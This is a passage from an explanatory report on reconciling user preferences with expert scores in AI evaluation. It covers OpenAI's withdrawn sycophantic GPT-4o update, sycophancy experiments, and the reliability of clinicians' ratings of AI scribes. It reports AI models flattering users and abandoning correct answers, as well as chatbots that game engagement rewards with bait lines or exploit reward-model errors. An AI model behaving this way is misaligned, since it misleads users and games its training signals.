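OpenAI tested the combined model offline, on fixed sets of questions, and reported that these evaluations "generally looked good". It also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small share of users and comparing their behaviour with that of other users. The measures included thumbs ratings, choices between two answers, and usage patterns. OpenAI says the results seemed to show that these users liked the model, but gives no figures. The A/B test was not an independent check, because it counted thumbs ratings and the model had been trained to get favourable ones.

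OpenAI's expert testers are experienced model designers who talk to each new version before release. Some said that this one "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style. Although staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, the testers did not explicitly flag it, and no evaluation used in the release decision measured it. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of a few people's impressions. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

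This was mainly a conflict between two kinds of preference rating. Users judged whether they liked an answer or the model. Testers also gave an overall impression, in sessions OpenAI calls "vibe checks", but they knew the Model Spec and were looking for faults. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI did not turn that written standard into a score for the release decision.

The testers' doubts deserved more weight than they got, because delaying a minor update does little harm and a bad one would reach the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. This case does not show that such impressions are reliable in general, since OpenAI does not report how often its testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. A vague complaint about tone was a weak basis for cancelling a release, though it was a good reason to postpone this one and find out what was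 wrong. Tests for sycophancy had been publicly available since 2023.

### Whether people rate sycophantic answers higher

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which reported those tests, also examined whether human ratings encourage the behaviour. The researchers took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data and had GPT-4 describe how the two answers in each differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user. They then estimated how much each feature raised an answer's chance of being preferred. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. No single feature shifted the probability by more than about six percentage points, but training can turn a small preference into a much larger change in a model's behaviour. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chances, so the raters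 weren't rewarding only agreement.

In a second test, Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts around 266 common misconceptions. Crowd workers chose between an answer that explained why the user was wrong and one that convincingly agreed with the user. They mostly preferred the truthful answer, but less reliably for misconceptions harder to recognise as false. These workers did not hold the misconceptions themselves and couldn't look anything up, so their mistakes are evidence that persuasive falsehoods can be hard to spot, but little evidence of whether people enjoy being agreed with. The sycophantic answers were also unusually persuasive because the researchers had used a reward model to pick each one from 4,096 attempts.

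*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three later preregistered experiments, with 2,405 participants in the United States, on how people react to AI answers about themselves. In two, participants imagined being in a personal conflict in which online forum users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read one AI reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that did one or the other.

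| Experiment | Participants | Quality of the reply | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral wording | 804 | +0.64 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, reply attributed to a person or an AI | 801 | +0.90 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +0.46 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

*Estimated effect of a sycophantic reply compared with a disapproving one, in points on seven-point scales.*

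People rated the sycophantic replies higher even though those replies made them less willing to apologise or make amends. In the first and third experiments, they also trusted the sycophantic model more and were about 13% more inclined to use it again. The effect on their judgement was about the same whether the wording was warm or neutral, and whether they thought a person or an AI had written the reply. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of participants who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones.

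The evidence of harm is strongest for the imagined conflicts, where outside readers had agreed that the participant's side was wrong. Nobody had judged the real conflicts, and Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say in a preprint with the same title that they deliberately chose ambiguous situations. Some of those participants may have been right, in which case an apology was not obviously the better outcome. The experiments also had no neutral replies, because participants tended to read neutral answers as approval. The higher ratings could therefore reflect that participants liked praise, disliked criticism, or both.

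*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) offers some evidence that users dislike criticism. Naveed and Fain created four versions of a chatbot by giving OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini different instructions. One put accuracy ahead of agreement, two were sycophantic to different degrees, and the last had no special instructions. Two hundred people each used one version to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard.

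On five-point scales, participants rated the accuracy-first version 0.78 points lower than the ordinary version for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust, after statistical adjustment. But they rated the sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary one. In a separate benchmark, where a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended with 81.9% of its answers correct, the ordinary version with 59.6% and the most sycophantic with 8.7%. The participants' ratings did not reflect the large difference in accuracy between the ordinary and most sycophantic versions.

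The policy questions had no correct answers, so participants did not knowingly prefer wrong ones. The accuracy-first version may also have seemed colder, because its instructions changed its manner as well as its willingness to disagree. In a second experiment, 198 people used the four versions to get feedback on emails they had written. A language model graded the final emails and rated them about equally good in every group. This suggests that sycophancy does not necessarily make the result worse, at least on a task this simple.

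### Confidence without better evidence

A chatbot can mislead people without saying anything false, by choosing examples that fit what they already believe. Suppose someone is trying to work out the rule behind sets of three numbers and guesses "even numbers that go up by two", when the real rule is "any numbers that go up". The chatbot could refute the guess with 3, 7, 20. If it offers 8, 10, 12 instead, the example is valid but misleading. Such sets are much more common under the guessed rule than under the real one, so even a careful reasoner who thinks the examples are typical will grow more confident in the wrong guess.

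*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) sets out this argument mathematically and tests it in an experiment with number sequences. The 105 participants who used a GPT model with its default behaviour became 5.4 points more confident between the first round and the third, a small effect (0.24 standard deviations). The chatbot had given them nothing false, so they would have had no obvious reason to press thumbs-down. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites other research from the same year which found that users are unlikely to notice sycophancy.

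### User reactions as a reward at Meta

An experiment at Meta is better evidence than the GPT-4o episode of what a reward based on user reactions can do. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which of the company's chatbot answers would receive a heart emoji, which users gave to about one message in a thousand. They then trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in the weight of this reward (0, 0.1 or 0.3). The weights for helpfulness and safety were fixed at 0.7 and 0.3.

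In a live test, the middle version received 9.7% more hearts than the version without the reward, and the version with the highest weight received 28% more. The most visible change was a more cheerful, "bubbly" tone. Helpfulness and safety scores fell, and helpfulness fell further at the higher weight. With too much weight on hearts, a model could also learn to end conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", which attracted hearts without helping users.

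The three versions differed only in the reward for hearts, so that reward must have caused these changes. The result makes OpenAI's explanation more plausible but doesn't confirm it, because Han and colleagues did not measure sycophancy and a heart probably expresses warmer feelings than a thumbs-up. Part of the fall in the helpfulness score may also reflect a difference in taste between hired raters and users, because the score came from a reward model trained on the raters' choices.

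### What OpenAI promised and what later tests found

In its first account, OpenAI said it would revise its training and system prompts to discourage sycophancy, give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and let more users test models before release. In its second account, it made more specific commitments to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including hallucination and personality, as reasons to block a release. If necessary, it would block a release on testers' judgement alone, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good".

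OpenAI still described thumbs data as often useful and did not promise to stop using it. Under the new policy, though, it could reject an update because of structured scores or expert impressions even if users approved of it. That would have addressed the main failure in April, when testers could raise doubts but OpenAI based its decision on the favourable numbers.

Naveed and Fain's benchmarks suggest that sycophancy remained common in at least one later OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini. Without special instructions, it agreed with the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time on three sets of questions where 50% would be neutral. When users said they really liked a piece of work, it gave more positive feedback in 94.7% of the comparisons that were not ties. The tests used a small model outside ChatGPT and did not include the withdrawn version of GPT-4o, so they can't show whether OpenAI had made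 progress.

A single sycophancy score would not be enough. The most sycophantic version abandoned correct answers far more often than the ordinary version, yet it was slightly less likely to give more positive feedback when a user liked the work. A release test that checked only whether a model sticks to the facts could miss a model that encourages an angry user to act on impulse. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) counted five main ways of measuring sycophancy in the research literature and found that researchers were not checking them against what people perceive as sycophantic.

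Other developers have found ways to notice when training on user data goes too far. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 versions of a social chatbot based on Llama 3.1, which its developers trained to increase engagement. For the twelfth version, the reward model scored the new answers above the old ones on 70.7% of user prompts but only 43.7% of internal prompts. In the live test, engagement depth fell by 2.9%. The developers now treat a large gap between the two win rates, or a win rate above 65%, as a warning. This would catch a model that has learned to exploit the reward model's errors, but not one that keeps people talking by flattering them, because engagement would rise.

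### The case for user feedback

User feedback can reveal needs that experts overlook. Han and colleagues argue that hired raters follow guidelines written by researchers and may not share the goals of the people who use a chatbot. In their data, users who gave a larger share of hearts or thumbs-up on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week, and those who gave more thumbs-down were less likely. This is only a correlation, since people who already like a chatbot may both praise it and come back. But a thumbs-down can reveal a failure that no test covers, such as advice that ignored what the user had asked for.

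Users also helped expose the problem with GPT-4o. OpenAI monitored their feedback after the release, and many complained publicly about the flattery. These complaints are consistent with the good A/B results, because a person may enjoy one compliment but find the model tiresome or worrying after a weekend of them. Users could also explain in their complaints what was wrong, while the A/B test had reduced reactions to a few aggregate measures.

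The episode also does not establish that the thumbs reward was the cause. Several changes went out together, and OpenAI said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. To isolate the reward's effect, the company would have to train the update with and without it and compare the two, as Meta did with hearts. Sycophancy can also arise without feedback from users. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. The tendency to give up a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent before the models were trained to be assistants and present in every version afterwards. That training includes imitating example answers as well as learning from preferences.

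Thumbs ratings can pick up some kinds of harm and miss others. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed ratings of conversations with Anthropic's Claude and found that those that seemed likely to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average when a user's actions or value judgements had actually been distorted, which suggests that some people regretted the result. But it stayed above average when the user's beliefs about reality had been distorted.

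## How reliable the expert scores are

In most of the cases so far, the expert score deserved more trust because the experts could check the output against its source. An expert can still overlook something or apply the criteria in an unusual way. Researchers can detect this by having several experts score the same outputs. If the experts disagree about which outputs are good, a single expert's score is weak evidence against a conflicting preference rating.

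Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses*, ran such a test on advice for people with diabetes. They built 12 cases from real recordings from wearable glucose sensors, combined with invented patient histories. Six senior diabetes specialists in the UK each answered 24 patient questions about two of the cases, and a system based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 answered the same 144 questions. Three specialists then scored each of the 288 answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, without knowing who had written it. Nobody scored their own answers.

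The AI answers averaged 4.37 and the specialists' answers 3.58. The raters agreed much less about individual answers than this clear gap suggests.

### How many raters a dependable score needs

Guo and colleagues measured inter-rater reliability with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the answers:

ICC = variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance between raters + remaining variance)

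Variance between raters arises because some are more generous than others. The remaining variance includes differences of opinion about particular answers and inconsistency. An ICC of 1 means every rater gives a particular answer the same score, and an ICC of 0 means the scores contain no information about which answers are better.

Averaging several raters makes a score more dependable. If one rater's reliability is r, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k raters:

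k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For overall quality, r was 0.272, so the reliability of three raters together should be 0.816/1.544, or about 0.53, which matches the published figure. Solving the formula for k gives the number of raters needed to reach 0.8, a common target.

| Quality | One rater | Three raters | Raters needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy | 0.087 | 0.223 | 42 |
| Guideline adherence | 0.102 | 0.254 | 36 |
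| Clarity | 0.214 | 0.449 | 15 |
| Personalization | 0.219 | 0.457 | 15 |
| Actionability | 0.324 | 0.590 | 9 |
| Empathy | 0.324 | 0.590 | 9 |
| **Overall quality** | 0.272 | 0.529 | 11 |

Accuracy, the quality for which expertise should matter most, had the lowest reliability. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.007 to 0.159, which corresponds to anything from 22 raters to more than 500.

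Suppose we pick two answers at random and have a different specialist score each one for accuracy. If the scores follow a normal distribution, there is about a 60% chance that they will rank the two answers as a very large panel would. Guessing would give 50%, and scores with a reliability of 0.8 would give 85%.

The ICC can be low even when raters are careful. If the answers are similar in quality, small differences of opinion make up most of the variation in scores. For example, if every answer is sound and raters waver between 4 and 5, the ICC will be close to 0 although nobody has missed a serious error. Some of the agreement that Guo and colleagues found probably came from the gap between the AI's answers and the specialists' answers. For overall quality, a single rater's reliability was 0.154 within the AI answers and 0.045 within the specialists' answers. One specialist's score is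 therefore almost useless for choosing between two answers by other specialists.

The difference between the averages is much more certain, because each average combines 432 ratings and random errors mostly cancel, but averaging doesn't remove biases the specialists share. They correctly guessed whether an answer came from a person or the AI in 80.7% of ratings, so a shared liking for the AI's style could have raised its scores. The AI's answers were also longer, at 211 words against 73, though a statistical adjustment showed no sign that length explained the difference in scores.

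Although the AI answers scored higher on quality, the same specialists raised safety concerns about them roughly as often (43 of 432 ratings) as about their colleagues' answers (45). Of the 23 comments explaining these concerns, 20 were about AI answers, and 13 of those were about whether a patient qualified for a type of diabetes drug under National Health Service rules. Comments were optional, so they can't show that the AI's errors were worse, but they suggest that the two sets of answers may have had different kinds of problem despite the similar counts.

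### High agreement between raters who rank notes differently

In the Suki study, Palm and colleagues used a different measure of agreement, rWG. It compares the variance of the raters' scores for one note, s², with the variance expected if they had picked their scores at random:

rWG = 1 − s²/σ²

On a five-point scale with every score equally likely, the variance σ² is (5² − 1)/12, or 2. If two raters differ by one point, their scores have a variance of 0.5, which gives an rWG of 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. Researchers commonly treat values above 0.7 as high agreement.

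Raters can get a high rWG without agreeing on which note is better, because the statistic compares them with imaginary raters who use 1 and 2 as often as 4 and 5. Suppose one rater gives note A a 4 and note B a 5, while another does the reverse. The rWG is 0.75 for each note. Two raters who chose between 4 and 5 by tossing coins would average 0.875, since they would match half the time and differ by one point the other half.

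Real scores can show the same pattern. In *A Bilingual Arabic-English Ambient AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation*, two groups of evaluators scored 55 notes on a modified PDQI-9. Their scores for freedom from hallucination were identical on 74.5% of notes and one point apart on the rest. The average rWG was therefore about 0.94, but the ICC was 0.00. On every item, the groups were within one point of each other on at least 96% of notes, while the ICCs ranged from −0.07 to 0.35. Perhaps nearly all the notes were free of hallucinations, leaving little for the evaluators to distinguish, but even then one could not use their scores to identify the worse notes.

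Whether reviewers' agreement counts as "good" depends heavily on the statistic used to measure it. *Quality Assessment of Physician Discharge Summaries*, which introduces a new scoring instrument, describes its agreement as moderate to good "depending on the reliability metric applied". In the Suki study, two reviewers usually scored within a point of each other, but the AI and physician notes differed by only 0.05 points on average, so this agreement does little to establish which set of notes was better.

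### The evidence behind PDQI-9

Much of PDQI-9's authority comes from a 2012 validation study. Gupta writes in *One score, nine dimensions, zero signal* that the study used nine inpatient notes from three patients' charts. Gupta is an engineer at Suki, which has an interest in how people evaluate scribes. If Gupta's description is correct, the sample was too small to establish how PDQI-9 performs across specialties, let alone on AI notes.

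Later researchers often relied on PDQI-9's reputation instead of testing its reliability with their own raters. *Natural Language Processing–Enabled and Conventional Data Capture Methods* calls PDQI-9 "known to be a reliable instrument" and says that testing inter-rater reliability was not practical. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* also credits it with high reliability, even though the study left out the ambiguous "useful" item. *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* describes PDQI-9 as validated, and one member of the research team calculated the scores.

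Reliability in one study doesn't necessarily carry over to another, because it depends on the raters and on how much the notes differ. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2017 test by Walker and colleagues on 220 emergency department notes. Two ratings of the same note had a correlation of 0.07, and the scores depended more on the rater than on the note.

Suki has since re-tested PDQI-9 on 84 pairs of notes from four specialties, written by two models it was considering for its product. Gupta reports that raters could not agree on what counted as a hallucination and that even their accuracy scores were unreliable. The same raters were also more consistent on one model's notes than on the other's. A data-formatting bug initially hid the worst disagreement. Suki's public summary gives no reliability figures, so these findings are still only the vendor's claims.

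Suki could benefit from discrediting an instrument on which AI scribes did badly in the veterans' study. But the claims also weaken the company's own earlier study, which used most of the same items, and they are consistent with the low figures from the other tests. Gupta also objects that the total score can hide a wrong dose, as it did in the metformin example. That would happen even if the raters agreed perfectly.

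### Experts who count errors also disagree

Raters annotating errors still have to decide what counts as an error, even if the method may seem more objective than a five-point scale. In *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues, 2022), five general practitioners checked the same five notes on each of 57 mock consultations, four written by AI and one by the doctor, with the recording available. The practitioners had trained on a practice note and met the researchers every week.

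The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Alpha was 0.541 for the number of incorrect statements and 0.374 for omissions, both below the 0.667 they cite as the lowest acceptable level. Even when two doctors counted the same number of errors, they did not always mark the same words.

Some of the disagreement came from mistakes in a difficult task, and some from different ideas about what a note should contain. Doctors whose own notes are thorough marked more omissions. In one note written by a doctor, the evaluators marked several medical conditions as incorrect because the patient had never mentioned them. The clinician who supervised the study found nothing wrong, because the doctor had reasonably inferred them. Moramarco and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether the task has a single correct answer.

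On average, the reviewing doctors still found clearly more errors in the AI notes, with 3.9 incorrect statements and 6.6 omissions per note, compared with 1.3 and 3.9 in the notes written by doctors. The AI models are now old, but a better AI scribe would not resolve the disagreement between the reviewers.

### A scribe audit that depends on the reviewer's instructions

In August 2026, Fox and colleagues published an audit of three commercial scribes, in which they measured how much the reviewer's standard matters. The scribes wrote 565 notes on 142 recorded, simulated or scripted consultations, including the 57 that Moramarco and colleagues used. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 searched every note and flagged 5,898 suspected errors as important enough to check.

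Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then read the full note and transcript for each suspected error, with instructions to reject it if they could defend doing so. A third model decided when they disagreed. Only 618 suspected errors remained, representing roughly 265 distinct errors because several searches could find the same mistake. Some scribes, for example, documented a physical examination after a telephone call. At least one error remained in 31.3% of the notes. The scribes had no patient records, which may explain some of the names and dates they invented. Excluding invented names and dates, the figure is 24.8%.

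The researchers then had Claude recheck 1,295 of the suspected errors under a more lenient instruction. This time, Claude was told to keep any error that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even a minor one.

| Reviewer | Suspected errors accepted | Notes with an accepted error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, strict instruction | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict instruction | 17.8% | 54.8% |
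| Both, with a third model to settle splits | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude, lenient instruction | 79.0% | 96.5% |

*Results for the same 115 notes.*

Changing the instruction made Claude accept about eight and a half times as many errors. Under the strict standard, the highest acceptance rate among the scribes was 4.5 times the lowest. Under the lenient standard, it was only 1.2 times the lowest, and two of the scribes swapped places in the ranking. So when a hospital compares error rates from two vendors, the difference may reflect the vendors' reviewers more than their scribes.

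The standard also affected which kinds of error reviewers confirmed. In the full audit, the strict reviewers confirmed 32% of suspected errors in doses and other values, 25% of suspected fabrications and 6% of suspected omissions. A reviewer can check a dose against the transcript, but has to judge whether a missing fact belonged in the note. Omissions made up 23% of the errors in this audit, compared with 54% to 86% in the earlier audits that Fox and colleagues use for comparison. Different reviewing standards could account for much of that gap.

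#### Whether clinicians confirmed the errors

A physician who co-wrote the paper reviewed 21 surviving errors and nine that the models had rejected despite rating them important, without knowing which were which. The physician accepted 20 of the surviving errors and all nine rejected ones. An independent clinician accepted all 12 surviving errors and all four rejected ones in a separate sample.

The clinicians differed more on severity. The physician agreed with the audit's grade for 16 errors and chose a higher one for four. The independent clinician agreed for nine and chose a lower one for three. No grade differed from the audit's by more than one level. Fox and colleagues attribute the opposite patterns to differences between the clinicians, but the two graded different errors, which could also explain the patterns. The audit had graded 476 of 617 errors as critical, so a clinician who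 consistently graded lower could make the scribes look much safer.

Together, the clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 suspected errors. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that this could mean nearly all of them were real, or that clinicians tend to accept whatever a reviewer has flagged. A checker who accepted 95% of everything would accept about 20 of 21 items, even if half the suspected errors were false. The independent clinician spent a median of two minutes per item, with a full note and transcript to consult. The researchers did not include deliberately false errors to see whether the clinicians rejected them, which they would have needed to do to separate the two explanations.

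Some evidence suggests that clinicians don't accept every error flagged to them. Fox and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors were genuine and agreed only a little better than chance (0.24 on a scale where 1 is full agreement). They also cite a scribe vendor's preprint in which clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of AI notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. The errors an expert reports may therefore depend on whether someone has already pointed out possible ones.

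Fox and colleagues work for a company that sells evaluation tools, so they have a reason to emphasize the problem. But they have published their instructions and the models' verdicts for others to check.

### Experts at different career stages

Experts may also disagree because they differ in experience and in how they would use an output. In *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology*, Sevgi, Antaki and colleagues (2025) tested AMIE, Google's medical AI system, on 100 written eye cases. Five ophthalmologists wrote the cases and a reference answer for each. Nine other ophthalmologists compared AMIE's answers with the reference answers without knowing which came from AMIE. These raters were three consultants (the most senior grade), three fellows training in a subspecialty, and three residents. One rater from each grade judged each case.

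Consultants preferred the AI answer in 36% of comparisons, fellows in 55% and residents in 67%. The raters also scored the answers against a rubric, and the AI did better on every criterion when all three groups were combined.

| Share of ratings | AI | Case authors |
|---|---|---|
| List of possible diagnoses "very appropriate" | 65.7% | 44.7% |
| Probable diagnosis included | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| Comprehensive and appropriate investigations | 88.7% | 56.0% |
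| Comprehensive and appropriate treatments | 82.3% | 54.0% |
| Management plan "appropriate" or better | 84.7% | 74.4% |

The consultants' preferences seem to conflict with the rubric scores, but Sevgi and colleagues do not report those scores by grade. The consultants may also have given the case authors higher rubric scores, but the other two groups outweighed them in the total.

The rubric may also have favoured the AI. The AI's largest leads were on investigations and treatments, where full marks required a "comprehensive" list. Raters could mark an answer down for missing tests but not for listing too many. In their comments, they complained about long lists of tests and treatments and asked for more emphasis on the most likely diagnosis. Sevgi and colleagues suggest that residents liked the AI's comprehensiveness while consultants preferred the more focused reference answers. An unnecessary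 test costs money and can worry a patient, so the consultants had a sensible reason to prefer an answer with a lower rubric score.

Raters using the rubric gave the reference answers full credit for including the intended diagnosis only 80.3% of the time. This is oddly low, because each case author had chosen that diagnosis, so nearly every reference answer should have included it. The raters may have overlooked a diagnosis that the case author mentioned in passing, while the AI listed its candidates more clearly.

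Seniority alone is not a good reason to side with the consultants. Before seeing any AI answers, residents ranked the correct diagnosis first in 90% of cases, consultants in 83% and fellows in 78%. Sevgi and colleagues suggest that residents did better because they are closer to general ophthalmology and exam-style learning, which the cases resembled. With only three people in each grade, the difference in preferences could reflect individual taste. The blinding was imperfect because the raters had reviewed AMIE's structured answers to the same cases in another part of the study. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the work.

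Which experts to ask depends on the decision. A hospital that wants a tool for residents should find out what residents can use, but residents' preferences would not show whether the extra tests are worthwhile. For that, it could ask doctors who know how often such tests change treatment.

### Weighing a conflict

When a preference and an expert score conflict, the one to trust is the one more likely to be right about the question at issue. Suppose a single expert's score identifies the more accurate of two answers 60% of the time, as in the calculation for the diabetes study, and a preference does so 55% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that the score is right when they disagree is

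(0.60 × 0.45) / (0.60 × 0.45 + 0.40 × 0.55) ≈ 55%

The conflict is then very weak evidence that the preference is wrong. With a panel whose scores are right 85% of the time, the chance that the score is right in a conflict rises to 82%. But if the people choosing could easily check the source and picked the more accurate answer 70% of the time, the single expert would be right in only 39% of conflicts, so the preference would be right more often.

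These percentages treat the average of a very large panel as the truth, so they overstate the experts' reliability if most experts miss the same errors. They also describe scores given without reasons. When an expert names a specific error, others can check it, but a low score for thoroughness is much harder to check. For example, if the recording has 500 mg and the note has 1,000 mg, it doesn't take 42 raters to decide which is right.

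Unreliable experts can still provide good evidence about a large set of outputs. Suppose reviewers flag 60% of the notes that contain a hallucination and wrongly flag 10% of those that don't. The gap between two systems' flag rates will then be half the gap between their real hallucination rates (0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50). The 11-point gap between the AI and physician notes in the Suki study would then correspond to a real gap of 22 points. Random mistakes like these would make the difference look smaller than it is. Only a bias against the AI notes, for instance from reviewers who recognised their style, would exaggerate it.

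A conflict is evidence against the expert score when the people who prefer the lower-scoring output know something relevant that the scorers didn't, or when the scoring criteria penalise something harmless. For example, the emergency doctors who had spoken to their patients could correctly include a symptom that reviewers marked as invented because it was not in the notes.

Sometimes neither judgement is wrong. A consultant can agree that the AI listed more of the appropriate tests and still prefer the shorter answer. Further scoring would not settle which answer is better until the hospital decides whether it wants a complete list of options or a recommendation about what to do next.

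## Rubrics, checklists and combined signals

A rubric makes an expert's reasons easier to check by dividing quality into specific criteria, such as whether a treatment plan gives the right dose of each drug. Once someone has written the criteria, another person or an LLM judge can mark each one as met or not met.

### A checklist built from clinicians' feedback

Clinicians who use Abridge's scribe can give each note one to five stars and add a comment. Zhou, Giorgi and colleagues (2025), in *From Feedback to Checklists*, turned about 7,700 comments on the Assessment and Plan section into a list of yes-or-no questions. Most of the researchers worked for Abridge. They built the list in four steps:

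1. They split the comments into eight batches and had GPT-4o write questions that reflected the complaints and the praise. "Yes" always meant a good note. This produced 97 questions.
2. They merged near-duplicates and dropped questions that did not apply to every visit or that required another section of the note. Fifty remained.
3. They tested whether an LLM judge could apply each question. A model took ten notes that passed the question and rewrote them so that they should fail. The researchers kept the question if the judge failed at least 70% of the rewrites, which left 40.
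4. They searched for the set of questions with the highest value of 0.5C + 0.5D − 0.0005k. Here C is the share of comments that the questions cover, D measures how little the questions overlap in the comments they cover, and k is the number of questions. The search settled on 25.

A note's score is the share of the 25 questions it passes. One question that failed the third step was whether the note avoids "unnecessary and speculative language". Clinicians evidently cared about this, but the judge could not apply the question reliably.

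The researchers compared the feedback checklist with ten questions that GPT-4o had written without seeing any feedback. Their main test used 109 pairs of Assessment and Plan sections that the company's clinical experts had compared. The preferred versions scored significantly higher on the feedback checklist, but not on GPT-4o's ten questions. This is a difference between averages, so it doesn't show how often the checklist scores the preferred version higher within a pair. The researchers kept only pairs in which at least two raters agreed on the better version, which probably made the test easier. Even so, they list poor agreement between raters as a weakness of their preference data.

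The researchers also tested whether the checklist questions a comment touched on could predict if it came with one star or five. Predictions from the feedback checklist were right 70% of the time, and those from the ten-question list 62%. Always guessing one star would also have been right 62% of the time, because 1,113 of the comments had one star and 680 had five. The feedback checklist therefore captured something about what clinicians like, though this test used the comments and not the notes themselves.

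Validating a checklist against raters' preferences favors checklists that miss the same errors the raters miss. Suppose raters choose the fuller note in 100 pairs, but in 20 of them that note has a wrong dose nobody noticed. A checklist that rewards only fullness agrees with the raters every time. A better checklist that also catches the wrong doses may agree in only 80 pairs, and a developer who chose by agreement would discard it. The checklist questions have the same limit, because they come from clinicians' complaints and praise.

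Testing on deliberately damaged notes avoids this problem because the researchers know what they changed. Zhou and colleagues deleted, repeated and shuffled sentences in 207 reference notes, and used another 67 notes with planted faults such as inaccuracies and hallucinations. Scores fell by an average of 2.30 on the feedback checklist and 0.91 on the ten-question list. If those figures count questions, the fall was about 9% of the questions on each list, and the feedback checklist's larger fall mostly reflects its greater length. However, only the feedback checklist detected repeated and shuffled sentences.

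Like the PDQI-9 total, the checklist gives every question the same weight. Two of the 25 questions ask whether medication details are accurate, and a third asks the same about the plan for each condition. At least five concern organization, repetition or irrelevant detail. The AI's metformin note, with its doubled dose, would fail two or three questions and score about 90%. A rambling note with the correct dose could fail five and score 80%. The checklist makes it easy to see why a note lost points, but it would still wrongly rank the note with the doubled dose above the rambling one. Zhou and colleagues mention weighting the questions as a possible improvement.

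### Rubrics written for a single visit

A general checklist can include an item on whether the doses are correct, while a rubric for one visit can specify 500 mg of metformin twice a day. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) collected 1,646 such rubrics from 20 clinicians, two for each of 823 encounters (736 real and 87 synthetic). Canvas Medical, which funded the work, used the rubrics to test its own scribe, Hyperscribe.

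For each encounter, a clinician read the transcript and the patient's history, compared three to five AI notes, and marked the best and the worst. The clinician then wrote a rubric of weighted criteria, and an LLM judge used it to score those two notes three times each. The researchers accepted a rubric only if the best note's lowest score was above the worst note's highest. Of 5,797 rubrics, 3,060 passed.

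The accepted rubrics gave the best note a median lead of 83 points out of 100, but this is weak evidence of their quality because the researchers had rejected every rubric that didn't produce a lead. The test also depends on which note the clinician preferred. If the clinician missed a false statement in that note, a rubric that doesn't penalize the statement will still pass. However, the clinician had the source at hand, and a colleague can later read the criteria and add the missing one.

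Every criterion begins with "Reward for" and has a positive weight. The researchers required one criterion on completeness and another on not repeating what was already in the chart, but none on accuracy. Clinicians could add criteria for accuracy and safety, but without one, an invented symptom would not lower the note's score.

OpenAI's o3 also wrote one rubric per encounter, without the best-and-worst test. The researchers then ran seven versions of Hyperscribe and scored ten notes per encounter from each. They used Kendall's tau to measure how similarly two rubrics ranked the ten notes.

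| Hyperscribe versions | Median note score | Tau, two clinicians' rubrics | Tau, a clinician's and the model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 83–84% | 0.47–0.57 | 0.34–0.44 |
| 5–7 | 94–95% | 0.38–0.43 | 0.42–0.46 |

For the later versions, the model's rubric agreed with a clinician's at least as well as two clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other. A tau of 0.42 means that two rubrics put about 71% of pairs in the same order, ignoring ties. The same LLM judge applied all the rubrics, so these figures compare the written criteria, not the clinicians' own readings of the notes.

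Much of the convergence came from the clinicians' side, where better notes' scores cluster near 100% and the notes become harder to rank. Shah, Hines and colleagues attribute the rest to improvement in the model's rubrics. But o3 wrote only 823 rubrics, one per encounter, so the rubrics apparently stayed the same while the notes changed. A likelier explanation is that the model's criteria happened to cover the differences that remained among the later notes.

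A clinician's rubric took about 18 minutes and cost roughly $29.50, while the model's cost about two cents. Shah, Hines and colleagues recommend using model rubrics for routine testing and clinicians' rubrics to check them. That is sensible for noticing when a new version gets worse overall, but similar rankings don't show that a model's rubric would catch a rare, dangerous error, because such an error hardly affects average agreement.

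### Specific items and global ratings

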